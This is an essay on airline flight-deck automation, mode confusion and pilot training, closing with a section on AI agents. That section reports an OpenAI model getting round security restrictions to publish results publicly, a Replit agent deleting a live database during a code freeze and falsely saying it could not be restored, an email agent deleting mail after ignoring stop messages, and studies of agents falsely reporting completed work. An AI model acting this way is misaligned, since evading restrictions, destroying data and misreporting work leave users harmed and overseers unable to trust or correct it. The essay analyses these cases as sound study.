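Three crews had already switched off the autopilot and never met the problem in that form. The others noticed it fairly quickly. Woltjer and colleagues did not think the event worth a full analysis and looked at only three crews. A pilot who has just selected a heading is presumably watching for the turn, so if the aircraft fails to turn, the regulating loop receives an error signal within seconds. The autothrust at Amsterdam in 2009 also failed to do what its crew expected, but for most of the descent its behavior matched what they wanted.

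Crew 6 was one of the three already flying by hand. On the second approach, it decided to engage the autopilot to reduce its workload, did so, and checked how well the autopilot was performing. Crews 10 and 12 disconnected the autopilot after it failed to follow the heading and never reconsidered using it, probably because they had seen it fail. Both went without help that they could have tested. But crew 10 was among the best crews on the second approach and crew 12 among the worst, so a crew's handling of this fault was a poor predictor of its performance on the rest of the flight.

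### Brussels or Amsterdam

For the A330, Woltjer and colleagues focused on how crews decided where to land. They grouped the crews by their scores on six of the experts' items about anticipation, such as collecting the weather at nearby airports and discussing the risk of a go-around. The four crews with four or more points all landed at Brussels. Of the five with three or fewer, four landed at Amsterdam, and crew 104 went to Brussels after two attempts at Amsterdam. The published figures cover nine of the ten crews.

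This split is partly circular because "do not land at Amsterdam" is one of the six items. Without it, crew 102, which went to Brussels, and crew 109, which landed at Amsterdam, would each have scored three points. The list reflects the experts' opinion that Amsterdam was the wrong choice, which is reasonable given the weather, but the designers had deliberately made the choice ambiguous.

The researchers then compared the crews over two five-minute periods. They counted lower-loop activity that directly changed the situation, such as extending the landing gear, as action, and higher-loop activity in which the crew made a plan as planning.

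| Period | Destination | Activities | Actions | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First five minutes after deciding to cancel the flight | Brussels | 17 | 23.5% | 76.4% |
| | Amsterdam | 27 | 48.1% | 51.8% |
| Last five minutes before deciding where to land | Brussels | 26 | 11.5% | 88.5% |
| | Amsterdam | 47 | 38.3% | 61.7% |

The early percentages match 4 actions out of 17 activities and 13 out of 27. Recoding three of the Brussels crews' activities as actions would raise their share to 41%, so the gap depends on how a few activities were coded. A similar gap in the second period makes it more believable.

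Between the two periods, the Amsterdam crews carried out 90 planning activities by the paper's count and the Brussels crews only 23, so the table does not separate crews who acted from crews who planned. Much of the Amsterdam crews' planning concerned the next few minutes, including the engines, the descent path, the weather close by, and a request to the controller for a heading. Woltjer and colleagues call this "getting stuck" on short-term planning. Long-term planning includes choosing an airport or asking for the weather at one.

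The researchers first plotted short-term and long-term planning over time and found no clear pattern. They then looked more closely at each crew's decision process and identified four strategies. Higher-scoring crews used two of them, both of which involved gathering information early and using it to think about the rest of the flight. Some lower-scoring crews got stuck and discussed where to land only when they were close to Amsterdam, where the weather came as a new surprise. The others decided quickly, based on little more than the Amsterdam weather, and considered no other airport. Their problem was closer to settling too early on one frame, which airline pilots had also described in interviews.

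The pilots' accounts after the flights fit this picture. In *Final report of research methods and results*, Rankin, Ekström and colleagues (2015) write that few of the crews who landed at Amsterdam had considered another airport, and the crews' reason was that Amsterdam was their home base. The weather on arrival surprised most of them. Crews who had got stuck felt short of time towards the end, while those with a fuller picture of their options did not. The pilots gave these accounts partly while watching a video of their own flight, and knowing how it turned out may have shaped what they remembered.

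### The ratios between the layers

The A330 crews ranged from 28 coded activities (crew 106) to 200 (crew 104). To compare them, Woltjer and colleagues divided each crew's numbers of targeting and regulating activities by its number of monitoring activities. They report that crews with higher scores did more targeting and less regulating per monitoring activity. The ratios below are calculated from the published counts because some of the printed ratios are rounded to one decimal place.

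| Crew | Anticipation items (of 6) | Targeting | Monitoring | Regulating | Targeting per monitoring activity | Regulating per monitoring activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 14 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 102 | 4 | 7 | 36 | 28 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| 106 | 6 | 5 | 14 | 5 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 108 | 6 | 6 | 33 | 18 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| **Average, higher-rated** | | | | | **0.25** | **0.60** |
| 103 | 2 | 3 | 47 | 31 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
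| 104 | 3 | 10 | 93 | 79 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| 107 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 109 | 3 | 5 | 19 | 17 | 0.26 | 0.89 |
| 110 | 2 | 5 | 19 | 12 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| **Average, lower-rated** | | | | | **0.16** | **0.66** |

The gap in targeting is more convincing, but crews 109 and 110 are exceptions, with higher ratios than three of the four crews in the better group. The gap in regulating is small and depends on single crews. Crew 107 had the lowest regulating ratio and one of the lowest scores. Excluding it would raise the lower-rated average to 0.76 and make the gap look substantial, while excluding crew 106 would raise the higher-rated average to 0.67 and eliminate the gap.

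Crew 106 earned all six points with the fewest activities of any crew. Crew 108 also earned six, with more than twice as many activities and half the targeting ratio. A crew may need to reconsider its goal only once if it does so at the right moment, and the targeting ratio doesn't measure timing.

### How far this supports the accident readings

Both experiments were small, and the paper has no statistical tests. The researchers refined their categories while looking at the data, including the division into short-term and long-term planning, so the second experiment did not test a prediction made from the first. Rankin and colleagues state in the project's 2015 report that the two experiments' results are not meant to be compared, because the analyses focused on different things. The recordings are confidential, so nobody outside the project can recode them.

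Some related evidence comes from Mohrmann and Field, who built a numerical measure of how crews switch between phases of problem solving. Better-scoring crews tended to spend more time in a cycle of identifying the situation, acting and planning for what might go wrong. That resembles movement between loops, but neither this result nor their finding on managing the next few minutes remained significant after statistical correction. The work is only a partial check because it came from the same project and most of the 14 crews had been taught a new strategy beforehand.

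Even a solid correlation would not establish the direction of cause. Moving between the loops may help a crew perform well. Alternatively, pilots who understood the engines better may have had more attention left for the weather and the choice of airport, and moved between loops because they were in control. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by prompting half the crews, at fixed times, to restate their goal and plan.

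The study supports one part of the layered reading of the accidents fairly well. Several accidents involved a decision that did not reach the lower control loops as a target, such as the wish to descend on Air France 447, or an observation that did not make it into the plan, such as the doubt about the aircraft's position near Cali. The simulator crews had the same two kinds of trouble, and no investigator had selected them for how their flights ended.

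The study gives much weaker support for interpreting mode errors as breakdowns between control layers. Both scenarios centred on engine trouble, and neither was designed to mislead a crew about the active mode. Woltjer and colleagues looked at how much activity passed between the control loops, whereas the crash near Strasbourg depended on whether what passed was correct. The captain there briefed an angle and a pilot dialled it in, which is the follow-through from plan to action that the study associates with good crews, but the number was in the wrong units. The A330 crews also had more time. They had hours of fuel and lost options when they got stuck, while the whole descent near Strasbourg lasted 58 seconds.

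The A330's autothrust fault is the event in the study that most resembles the accidents. The autothrust worked in one mode and dropped out in another, and no display or manual explained why. A crew would have had to work out the rule by trying modes and watching what happened. The recordings may well show which crews did so and in which loop they noticed, but the published analysis tracked the crews' choice of airport.

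## Changes to displays, training and procedures

The Man4Gen crews had to work with existing displays, modes and training. Manufacturers, airlines and regulators can change all three, and have been trying to since the 1990s. Some of their measures improve the information the automation gives pilots, and others improve how pilots give it instructions. The rest prepare pilots to run the lower control loops themselves.

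One broad official review is the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group's *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013). Regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers, including Sarter and Woods, wrote it for the FAA to update a report from 1996. They drew on accidents, incidents, normal flights and interviews, and arrived at 29 findings and 18 recommendations. The group did not use control loops, but the findings about pilots and automation can be sorted by link:

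| Link | Weakness found | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Automation to pilots | Mode confusion errors continue | Better training and procedures now; clearer feedback on mode changes in later designs |
| Pilots to automation | FMS programming errors continue | Better guidance on using the FMS now; fewer and simpler modes later |
| Pilots in the lower loops | Weak skills in stalls, in upsets and after taking over from automation | Standards for manual flying, with regular chances to practise it |

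### Whether pilots read the annunciator

The value of the flight mode annunciator depends on how pilots read it. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes a study of this by a team from Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois that included Sarter and Christopher Wickens. Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots from two US airlines each flew a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles while the researchers recorded where they looked. Changes of runway, altitude and speed made the pilots reset VNAV repeatedly. Three times, the experimenters artificially changed a mode on the annunciator to see whether the pilot would notice.

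The pilots looked at basic values such as speed and altitude far more than at the annunciator. They often failed to check modes they had just selected and often missed automatic changes. In other cases they looked at the mode but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. Both kinds of failure bear on the dispute about complacency and sensemaking. The researchers blamed weak monitoring, low observability and gaps in the pilots' understanding of the modes.

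The pilots' habit of relying on speed and altitude is reasonable most of the time, because these show whether the aircraft is flying as it should, whichever mode is engaged. They mislead when the values look right but the mode is wrong, as when Asiana 214's speed passed through the correct value as it fell.

Displaying the mode is only part of the solution. Rosenkrans cites a 1995 simulator report in which researchers induced vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Although the annunciator showed every change normally, 11 of 12 pilots deviated significantly from the intended flight path.

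Airlines have mostly responded with procedures. The US airline association advised pilots to scan the annunciator deliberately, not only to confirm their own selections, because so many modes change without pilot action. Another common recommendation is to call out every mode change, but pilots can call out only the changes they notice. Rosenkrans reprints a December 2007 report by a Boeing 737 captain whose flight director dropped out of heading mode after the aircraft hit another aircraft's wake. Neither pilot noticed until a controller corrected them, when they were about 70 degrees off course.

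A second pilot helps less if both pilots look at the same things at the same time. In *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, Jarvis (2017) tracked the eye movements of 17 Boeing 737 crews and suggests that some of the monitoring investigators call inadequate may be two pilots monitoring in parallel.

Controllers provide a more independent check because they compare the aircraft's path with the clearance and do not rely on the route in the FMS, which may contain the error. In the incident reports that Trippe and Mauro analysed, controllers noticed 69% of the course deviations before the pilots or at the same time. The controller at Cali had no radar, so this check was missing.

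### Displays that show what comes next

In 2006 the FAA amended its rule on flight guidance systems for the first time since 1964, in step with European regulators. According to Rosenkrans, manufacturers must now consider known sources of confusion, including a single switch that sets several kinds of target, which was part of the problem with the A320 panel at Strasbourg. In accompanying guidance, the FAA advises that the display draw attention to an armed mode when it engages, for example by boxing and flashing it for ten seconds.

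The evidence that a temporary box around each mode change helps pilots notice it is weak. In Boeing's research, pilots missed 30 to 40% of mode changes even though a green box appeared around each one. They might have missed more without the box, so it may still be worth having. The FAA could cite studies showing that poor mode awareness was a hazard, but that does not show that a box reduces the hazard.

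The advice also includes what some specialists call "bark before bite". If the autopilot is holding a sustained control input to compensate for something unusual, such as ice on one wing, an alert should sound before the autopilot reaches its limits and disconnects. The pilot can then take over knowing that the aircraft is out of balance. Such an alert suits problems that build up slowly, like the stabiliser movement at Nagoya, but it could have done little for Air France 447, where the autopilot lost its speed data within seconds.

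With either kind of alert, the pilot learns that something has changed but must still work out the consequences. Trippe and Mauro called for displays that show the path the aircraft will fly as programmed. Typical displays do not show this clearly, so a programming error can go unnoticed until the aircraft is well off its intended path.

Mumaw, in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, proposes an "interpreter" display, an extra screen that could be added to existing aircraft to show in simple graphics what the autoflight system is doing and what it will do next. In the earlier example of an autopilot with two modes, the display could show a level path continuing at 10,000 feet after the pilot enters 8,000, so the pilot would see immediately that the aircraft was not going to descend as expected.

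Mumaw writes that a handful of earlier redesigns removed or reduced pilots' confusion and errors, which is some evidence that better displays help. His own display had gone through only initial evaluation. The PARC/CAST working group found that features added to older flight decks increase what crews have to know and sometimes confuse them, and his display would have the same drawback. Pilots who seldom look at the annunciator would have to look at one more screen. A useful trial would measure how often pilots looked at the new display on long, uneventful flights, as well as whether they understood it.

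### Simpler commands and smaller steps down

Pilots' commands to the automation can be as ambiguous as its displays. Sherry and colleagues describe an autopilot whose vertical speed wheel had two functions. Usually, turning it changed the rate at which the aircraft flew to the selected altitude. If the autopilot had already begun to level off at that altitude, turning the wheel cancelled the level-off, and the aircraft flew away from the altitude. Nothing on the panel showed which function was active.

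Sherry and colleagues' remedy was a web-based tutor for pilots, built from a model of the actual autopilot software. The pilot carries out air traffic controllers' instructions on a simulated panel and gets immediate feedback. Labels over the controls show what each one would do at that moment. The tutor gradually removes these labels because the real panel has none. They planned an experiment to compare the tutor with ordinary manuals, but their paper gives no results.

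Rosenkrans describes a future flight guidance system that Boeing researchers designed to remove mode ambiguity. It has seven modes covering everything from taxiing to landing, compared with about 25 on a typical airliner. Its labels name what the aircraft does, such as "climb" or "left turn", and each automated method of flying corresponds to a manual one. That correspondence should help, since pilots find automation easier to explain when it does what a pilot flying by hand would do.

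Engineers can also look for sources of mode confusion before an aircraft flies. A team from NASA and the avionics maker Rockwell Collins ran formal analysis on a simplified model of a regional jet's flight guidance and found hidden modes, ignored pilot inputs and unintended side effects in its logic. The analysis did not measure how often these would confuse a crew.

After a surprise, the crew can redirect the automation by stepping down one level. For example, a crew surprised by VNAV can switch to the mode control panel, taking back regulating while the autopilot keeps tracking. If they disconnect everything, they have to do both regulating and tracking when they are least sure of the situation.

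Trippe and Mauro found that crews used some automation to recover in 55% of the cases where the level of automation was clear, and went to manual control in 45%. After surprises in VNAV, 42% of crews flew by hand, 32% stayed in VNAV and 22% moved to the panel. Many crews therefore recovered without disconnecting. The reports cannot show which response was safest, because crews fitted their response to the problem, and a crew that crashed would not have filed a report.

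Stepping down to a lower level of automation also helps only if the fault lies in the automation the crew stop using. At Cali, selecting a heading on the panel and holding a level altitude would have stopped the FMS from steering the aircraft. At Amsterdam, selected modes did not protect the crew because the autothrust was still using the false height.

Pilots' own actions set off 140 of the 213 surprises whose origin Trippe and Mauro could establish, and in 73 of those 140 the pilots were trying to comply with an instruction from air traffic control. Trippe and Mauro suggest restructuring arrival and approach procedures so that crews face fewer late changes. This would help even without more training in mode logic. The PARC/CAST working group recommended clearer standard phrases for amended clearances, better planning of runway changes, and company policies that encourage crews to tell controllers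 when they cannot comply.

### What hand flying keeps in practice

The PARC/CAST working group wanted airlines to identify suitable occasions for manual flying. It also wanted their policies to focus on managing the flight path, with automation as one tool among others and the pilots responsible at all times. The FAA's 2022 advisory circular gives pilots the same responsibility.

How much manual practice helps depends on which skills have faded. A team led from NASA's Ames Research Center tested 16 active 747 pilots in a simulator, where they flew some segments on full automation, some by hand with the flight director, and some by hand without it. When they flew the arrival by hand on basic instruments, they strayed substantially from only one of 48 assigned courses. They made speed errors on 15% of assignments, compared with 8% on the autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant.

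The pilots did noticeably worse when they had to do the thinking that automation normally does, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step, and recognising failed instruments. The experimenters had secretly switched off the alerts for these failures, and in one of them every airspeed display in the cockpit was wrong. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

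In ECOM's terms, tracking had survived well, while parts of regulating and monitoring had decayed. The usual form of practice exercises tracking rather than the skills that decayed. Eleven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on, but only two ever practised with both off. A pilot who follows the flight director's bars is tracking targets that the automation still chooses. This gives no practice in choosing a pitch and thrust to aim for, which the crew of Air France 447 lacked.

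The experiment was small and compared skills within one group of pilots. It did not show that flying without the flight director restores skills that have faded. That seems likely, but airlines that encourage manual flying are relying on judgement about how much practice pilots need and what kind.

### Emergencies that pilots do not expect

Rehearsing an emergency can leave pilots able to handle it only in the form they rehearsed. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes a 2013 experiment by Steve Casner of NASA and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams. In a simulator, 18 active 747 pilots all responded correctly to emergencies presented as they are in training. The pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies occurred in circumstances they had not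 practised.

Geven argues that standard drills do not train pilots to recognise a failure. A pilot who knows that an engine is about to fail at take-off practises the response without having to work out what has happened. The Air France 447 crew's simulator exercise in unreliable airspeed had also left out this step.

Casner and his colleagues showed a gap in training but did not test a way to close it. Researchers in the Netherlands later tested one with 20 airline pilots in a simulator that behaved like a light twin-engined aircraft. All practised handling engine and rudder failures for about half an hour. Ten pilots knew which failure was coming and repeated each kind in a block. The other ten knew only that a failure would occur, and its type, timing and side varied, as did the wind.

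In a test flight at a different airport, one engine gradually lost power and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air. Three in that group had responded to the aircraft's roll by adding power, which increased the imbalance between the engines and made the roll worse.

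This is a large difference for so little training. Pilots given varied practice looked worse during the sessions because they took longer to identify the failures. An airline that judged its training by how smoothly the sessions went would choose the less effective kind.

The same pilots also faced an unrelated surprise, an airspeed display that read lower and lower after take-off. The varied group took an average of 118 seconds to identify it and the predictable group 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had included this test as a control and expected no difference. The result suggests that varied practice taught a principle, how speed and uneven thrust affect control, rather than a general ability to deal with surprises. The test came shortly after the practice, so it is weak evidence of what pilots would remember a year later.

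The case for training pilots to handle stalls and upsets, in which an aircraft leaves its normal range of attitude or speed, rests mainly on accidents such as Air France 447. The PARC/CAST working group identified stall and upset handling as a weakness in pilots' skills, and in 2015 the FAA published guidance on upset training while its European counterpart proposed new requirements. Waiting for a controlled trial before acting on such accidents would be hard to justify, but the results on varied practice suggest that a stall exercise announced in advance may have the same weakness as the older drills.

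### Why the problems have lasted

In 2024, Dekker and Woods still described accidents with misbehaving automation as a recurring problem. Part of the reason is that the industry changes training before it changes interfaces. In 2000, Mumaw said that better training was needed in the short term and that new interfaces would take longer. In 2013, the PARC/CAST working group divided its recommendations on mode awareness in the same way. Two decades after his first talk, Mumaw found that the interfaces on the newest jets had changed little.

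He attributes this to economics. Airlines want pilots to move between versions of an aircraft on one licence qualification, known as a common type rating, and a new interface puts that at risk. It also adds training costs and makes certification less predictable. Because airliners stay in service for decades, a better flight deck that appears only on new models reaches a small part of the fleet at first.

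The PARC/CAST working group noted that accidents are now so rare that it is very hard to justify the cost of further safety changes. Accidents are also too rare for their numbers to show within a few years whether a new display works. Incident reports are more plentiful, but few sources record the occasions when pilots prevented trouble. Even a successful change may be hard to see in the figures, because each event can have many contributing factors. A team that analysed 18 events in which crews lost awareness of the aircraft's state found between six and 11 factors in each.

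Continued reports of mode confusion do not prove that the measures failed. Traffic has grown, and crews use the FMS for more of each flight than they did in 1996, so the same number of errors could mean a lower rate. The working group credited better automation, training and procedures with part of the improvement in safety since then, but could not say how much each had contributed. The measures that airlines can adopt most cheaply, such as calling out modes and scanning the annunciator, are among those with the least experimental support.

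## Modes, instructions and false reports in AI agents

Like pilots, people who supervise AI agents give a target to a system that then acts on its own, and they have to notice when it starts pursuing a different one. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a task through a series of actions on software or other tools. A coding agent, for example, reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands until the task appears finished.

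ECOM's loops fit an agent session fairly well. Tracking covers each edit or command, and regulating covers choosing the next step and checking its result. Monitoring covers the plan, and targeting covers the goal and any limits on how to reach it. The user usually sets the goal and limits and leaves the rest to the agent, so the user starts in roughly the same role as a pilot when the FMS manages the path.

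In most of the accidents where the automation kept running, the crew were wrong about its mode, the plan held a wrong target, or a sensor supplied false data. All three problems have counterparts in AI agents, though some are closer than others.

### Permission modes

Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, has six permission modes, which set what the agent may do without asking the user. Anthropic describes them in its documentation roughly like this:

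| Mode | What the agent does without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reads files and runs commands that change nothing |
| Accept edits | Also edits files and runs common file commands, including deletions, inside the working folder |
| Plan | Explores and writes a plan, but leaves the source files alone until the user approves it |
| Auto | Most things, while a second model reviews the riskier actions and can block them |
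| Don't ask | Only what the user approved in advance; the program refuses everything else |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything |

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a smaller set of modes: read-only, "workspace-write" and full access. A separate setting controls when the agent must stop for approval. In workspace-write, the default for local work, Codex edits project files without asking, while Claude Code in Manual mode asks before most edits. A user of both has to remember which rules apply, like a pilot who has just changed aircraft types.

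Claude Code's status bar names the active mode, so it does the job of the flight mode annunciator. Several details in Anthropic's documentation resemble known sources of mode confusion on the flight deck:

- In plan mode, pressing Shift and Tab normally leaves the mode. If the agent has just presented its plan for approval, the same keys approve the plan, and the agent starts editing. An autopilot's vertical speed wheel had a similar double function.
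- Plan mode does not always block edits. In a terminal session where the user has made bypass mode available, the program still instructs the agent not to edit, but any edit it attempts will run. Anthropic lists only one status-bar label for plan mode.
- Auto mode pauses after the reviewing model has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total, and the program goes back to asking the user. When the user approves the next action, auto mode resumes, so one approval has a second effect.
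- "Accept edits" also lets the agent delete and move files in the working folder, which the name does not suggest.

Recent versions of Claude Code start most interactive sessions in auto mode, but older versions started in Manual on some business accounts. The program shows a notice the first time a session starts in auto mode.

These conditions can produce mode confusion. The maker has documented them, whereas pilots had no such documentation for MCAS. But documentation describes how software should behave, not how often users misjudge it. Many of the automatic changes also make the agent more cautious. For instance, if auto mode isn't available, the session starts in Manual, and a user who misses this loses some time because the agent is waiting for their input. The risk is plausible, but there is much better evidence for a kind of mode confusion that involves no named mode.

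### Limits that drop out of a long session

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. During a session, this text includes the user's instructions, the files the agent has read and the results of its commands. When the window is nearly full, the program that runs the agent usually performs compaction: it has the model summarise the session, discards the original text and continues from the summary. If the summary leaves out a limit the user has set, the agent no longer has it, but the user can reasonably assume it still applies.

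Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, reported such a case in February 2026 in a post reproduced by Willison (2026). She had connected OpenClaw, an AI agent that can operate a person's accounts, to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and according to Yue the instruction was lost in the process. The agent began deleting her emails in bulk and continued despite several messages telling it to stop, until she reached the computer it was running on.

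The explanation of the cause comes from Yue herself. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her saying that she had earlier deleted the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and that she had not worked out whether she had missed one. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also attributes the explanation to her.

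Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether compaction could do this. In each of 100 sessions, they gave an agent an inbox, asked it to suggest deletions, and told it not to act until instructed. Once the session passed 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), they compacted it with the same summarising prompt as in Yue's case, then sent a neutral message such as "continue".

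| Condition | Sessions with an unapproved deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the limit restated | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the limit in only 25 sessions and dropped it in 75. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the limit was missing (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it was kept (8%). Most sessions missing the limit still had no deletions, so a user could go through several compactions without a problem before one was followed by a deletion.

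Restating the limit helped less than one might expect. One reason may be that compaction can change the goal as well as drop the limit. In Wang and colleagues' example session, the summary changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam. An agent given that summary and a restated limit has conflicting instructions.

This closely fits the definition of mode confusion. The user believes the agent is only making suggestions when it is acting, and the change is indirect because it results from the length of the session rather than from a command. A pilot who misses an indirect mode change can still read the new mode on the annunciator, but Yue had no such display.

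The inbox experiment used one fairly small model, gpt-oss-120b, but larger ones lose limits too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on tasks that take hours. In one test, the agent had to rebuild an existing program from scratch and was told not to copy the original, use the internet, or wrap the original in new code. On average, about one of these three rules was missing from the summary after the first compaction, and about two were missing after the tenth.

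The agents' scores barely changed. How early compaction started made no measurable difference for the two models with the largest context windows that compacted often enough to judge. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can recover its progress by rereading its own files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. In records of real sessions between users and coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what not to touch about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

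A supervisor who judges the agent by its progress will therefore see nothing wrong. Prompts for summaries generally call for the objective, the state of the work and the next steps, and a summary can include all three while leaving out every limit on what the agent may do. The studies measure somewhat different things, though. Salle and colleagues counted rules missing from summaries, and an agent that has lost a rule doesn't necessarily break it. They also chose two programs on which cheating was less common than on others.

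A second reviewer does not necessarily help. In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewing model blocks actions that violate limits the user has stated in the conversation, such as "don't push". Anthropic warns that the reviewer rereads these limits from the conversation at each check, so compaction can remove a limit for both the agent and the reviewer. Two sensors on an airliner that can fail from the same cause would pose a similar problem. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, a setting outside the conversation that blocks an action in every mode.

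How long an instruction lasts also depends on which file the user writes it in, even if the files are similar. Anthropic explains that Claude Code reloads most of its startup files after compaction, including a project's main instruction file. It summarises rules that apply only to particular folders along with everything else. A user has to know this in advance.

### Wrong targets, carried out well

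Near Cali, the FMS flew the aircraft accurately towards the wrong beacon because a pilot had selected it. An AI agent can also work skilfully towards something its user did not want, but it often has to choose between several sources of instructions, whereas an FMS uses what the crew have entered.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test of an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave it the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's own instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions and spent about an hour finding a way around the security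 restrictions meant to stop it from reaching the outside world.

The improvement was good enough that several other participants used it. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but the other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. A crew that notices a wrong turn early can usually turn back, but here a quick correction could not undo the publication.

In ECOM's terms, the user's limit and the contest's rules were competing targets for where the results should go. VNAV also has competing targets, but it selects among them by fixed rules that a pilot could in principle learn. The model's choice between the two instructions followed no written rule, and OpenAI could find out which one it would follow only by watching it.

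The most publicised case fits less well. In July 2025, an AI agent made by Replit, a company that lets people build software by describing it, deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses. SaaStr counted 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles in the database. The agent did this during a "code freeze", when nobody was supposed to change anything. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had repeated that instruction eleven times in capital letters.

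It is tempting to describe this as an agent that misread its goal, but there isn't much evidence of what goal the agent was pursuing. According to Fortune (2025), it produced text attributing the deletion to panic after its database queries came back empty. That text is an explanation written afterwards by the same model, and a reader should give it far less weight than a flight recorder. SaaStr's own list of causes points to the setup around the agent:

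- The agent worked on the same database that customers used. SaaStr had assumed that there were two.
- Replit had no way of enforcing a freeze, so the freeze existed only as words in the conversation.
- There was no planning-only mode in which the team could talk to the agent without giving it the power to change things.

By this account, the Replit incident was at least partly a mode error, because the user believed the system was in a frozen state that did not exist. Compaction removed the instruction in Yue's case, but nothing suggests it did so here. The Replit agent may well have had the instruction and acted against it.

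Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development and live databases, make it easier to restore earlier versions, and add a planning-only mode. Separating the databases would have prevented this loss whatever the agent was trying to do. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would make a freeze enforceable, presumably because a user has to leave that mode to get any work done.

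### Reports from the loop being checked

After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. He tried anyway and recovered it. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so the statement may have been a confident guess. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged it if he had known then what he knew now.

The crew at Amsterdam had evidence independent of the faulty altimeter, such as the falling speed on their displays. A person supervising an AI agent often has only the agent's final message, and so judges and corrects the work based on the agent's own report instead of the result.

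In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, the Tara Research Team (2026) asked twelve models to review a set of files and compared each final report with the log of what the agent had opened. In 67.9% of runs, the agent did not read every file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading: it either falsely described the review as complete or did not mention the unread files. This share ranged from 59% to 96% across models. Overall, about 55% of runs were incomplete and ended in a misleading report.

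The false reports also hid real failures. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that wrongly reported a complete review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything. Agents covered more of the files when they were made to delegate work to other agents, but most of the remaining incomplete reviews had misleading reports.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares agents' statements with the state of the system they worked on. In one of its tests, AppWorld, agents carry out tasks in personal apps, and a database shows whether each task was done. Agents that explicitly signal when they have finished reported success in 75.8% of their failures.

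That percentage is a share of failures, so it doesn't by itself show how often agents fail. Suppose an agent completes 80% of its tasks and always reports success when it does. It also reports success on about three-quarters of the tasks it fails, or 15% of all tasks. About 95% of its tasks then end in a report of success, and 80 of every 95 such reports are true. A supervisor who reads "done" can therefore be about 84% confident that the task is complete, compared with 80% before reading it. The report looks like confirmation but adds very little information.

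In the same paper, false reports of success were more common on easier tasks, where agents declared completion after little exploration. Supervisors probably check easy tasks least, which makes the problem worse. Models that reason at length before answering did no better. One of them had the highest rate of false reports on a second test, at 79%, and wrote out arguments that the task was complete without checking whether it was.

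Using another model as the judge is not a reliable fix. The judges in this study treated long, complicated sequences of actions as a sign of success, even when the agent had only read data and changed nothing. Such a judge adds little, like a second pilot who watches the same instruments as the first. Simple statistical classifiers detected false success reliably, but only within each benchmark, so they may depend on wording that differs elsewhere.

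An agent can complete a task and still report on it falsely. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a report can misdescribe what the agent observed, what a file contains or why a fix works, even when the fix itself is good. A test of the fix would pass, and the error would do its damage later, when someone relied on the explanation, much as a false belief about the mode does no harm until the mode matters. The paper cites a recommendation by Hasan and Biswas to tie status reports to records of commands, comparisons of old and new files, and checks of the system's state.

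Of the breakdowns seen in aviation, researchers have measured false data the most in AI agents. They designed their tests to expose the problem, using tasks that invite shortcuts, such as reading every file, so the results shouldn't be read as rates for ordinary use.

### Finite modes and open-ended goals

An airliner's autoflight system is complicated, but its modes and targets are finite, and engineers wrote them all down. Given the same state and inputs, the autopilot does the same thing every time.

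The permission modes of an agent are finite in the same way, but they specify only what the agent may do without asking, not what it is trying to do. The agent breaks a task into subgoals as it works, and nobody lists these beforehand. In the NanoGPT case, publishing on GitHub became a goal, and getting past the security restrictions became a subgoal. An aircraft in VNAV, by contrast, levels off at the altitude set in the pilots' window and does not look for a way to change that setting.

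The main difference from the aviation cases is that an AI agent can take part in targeting, which stays with the pilots on the flight deck even when the FMS manages the path. An agent that orders its own tasks already runs much of the monitoring loop, and it takes part in targeting when it decides which of two conflicting instructions to follow. In the NanoGPT case, the agent derived a subgoal from text it had read and did not invent a goal of its own, but this makes little difference to the supervisor, who had set a different goal.

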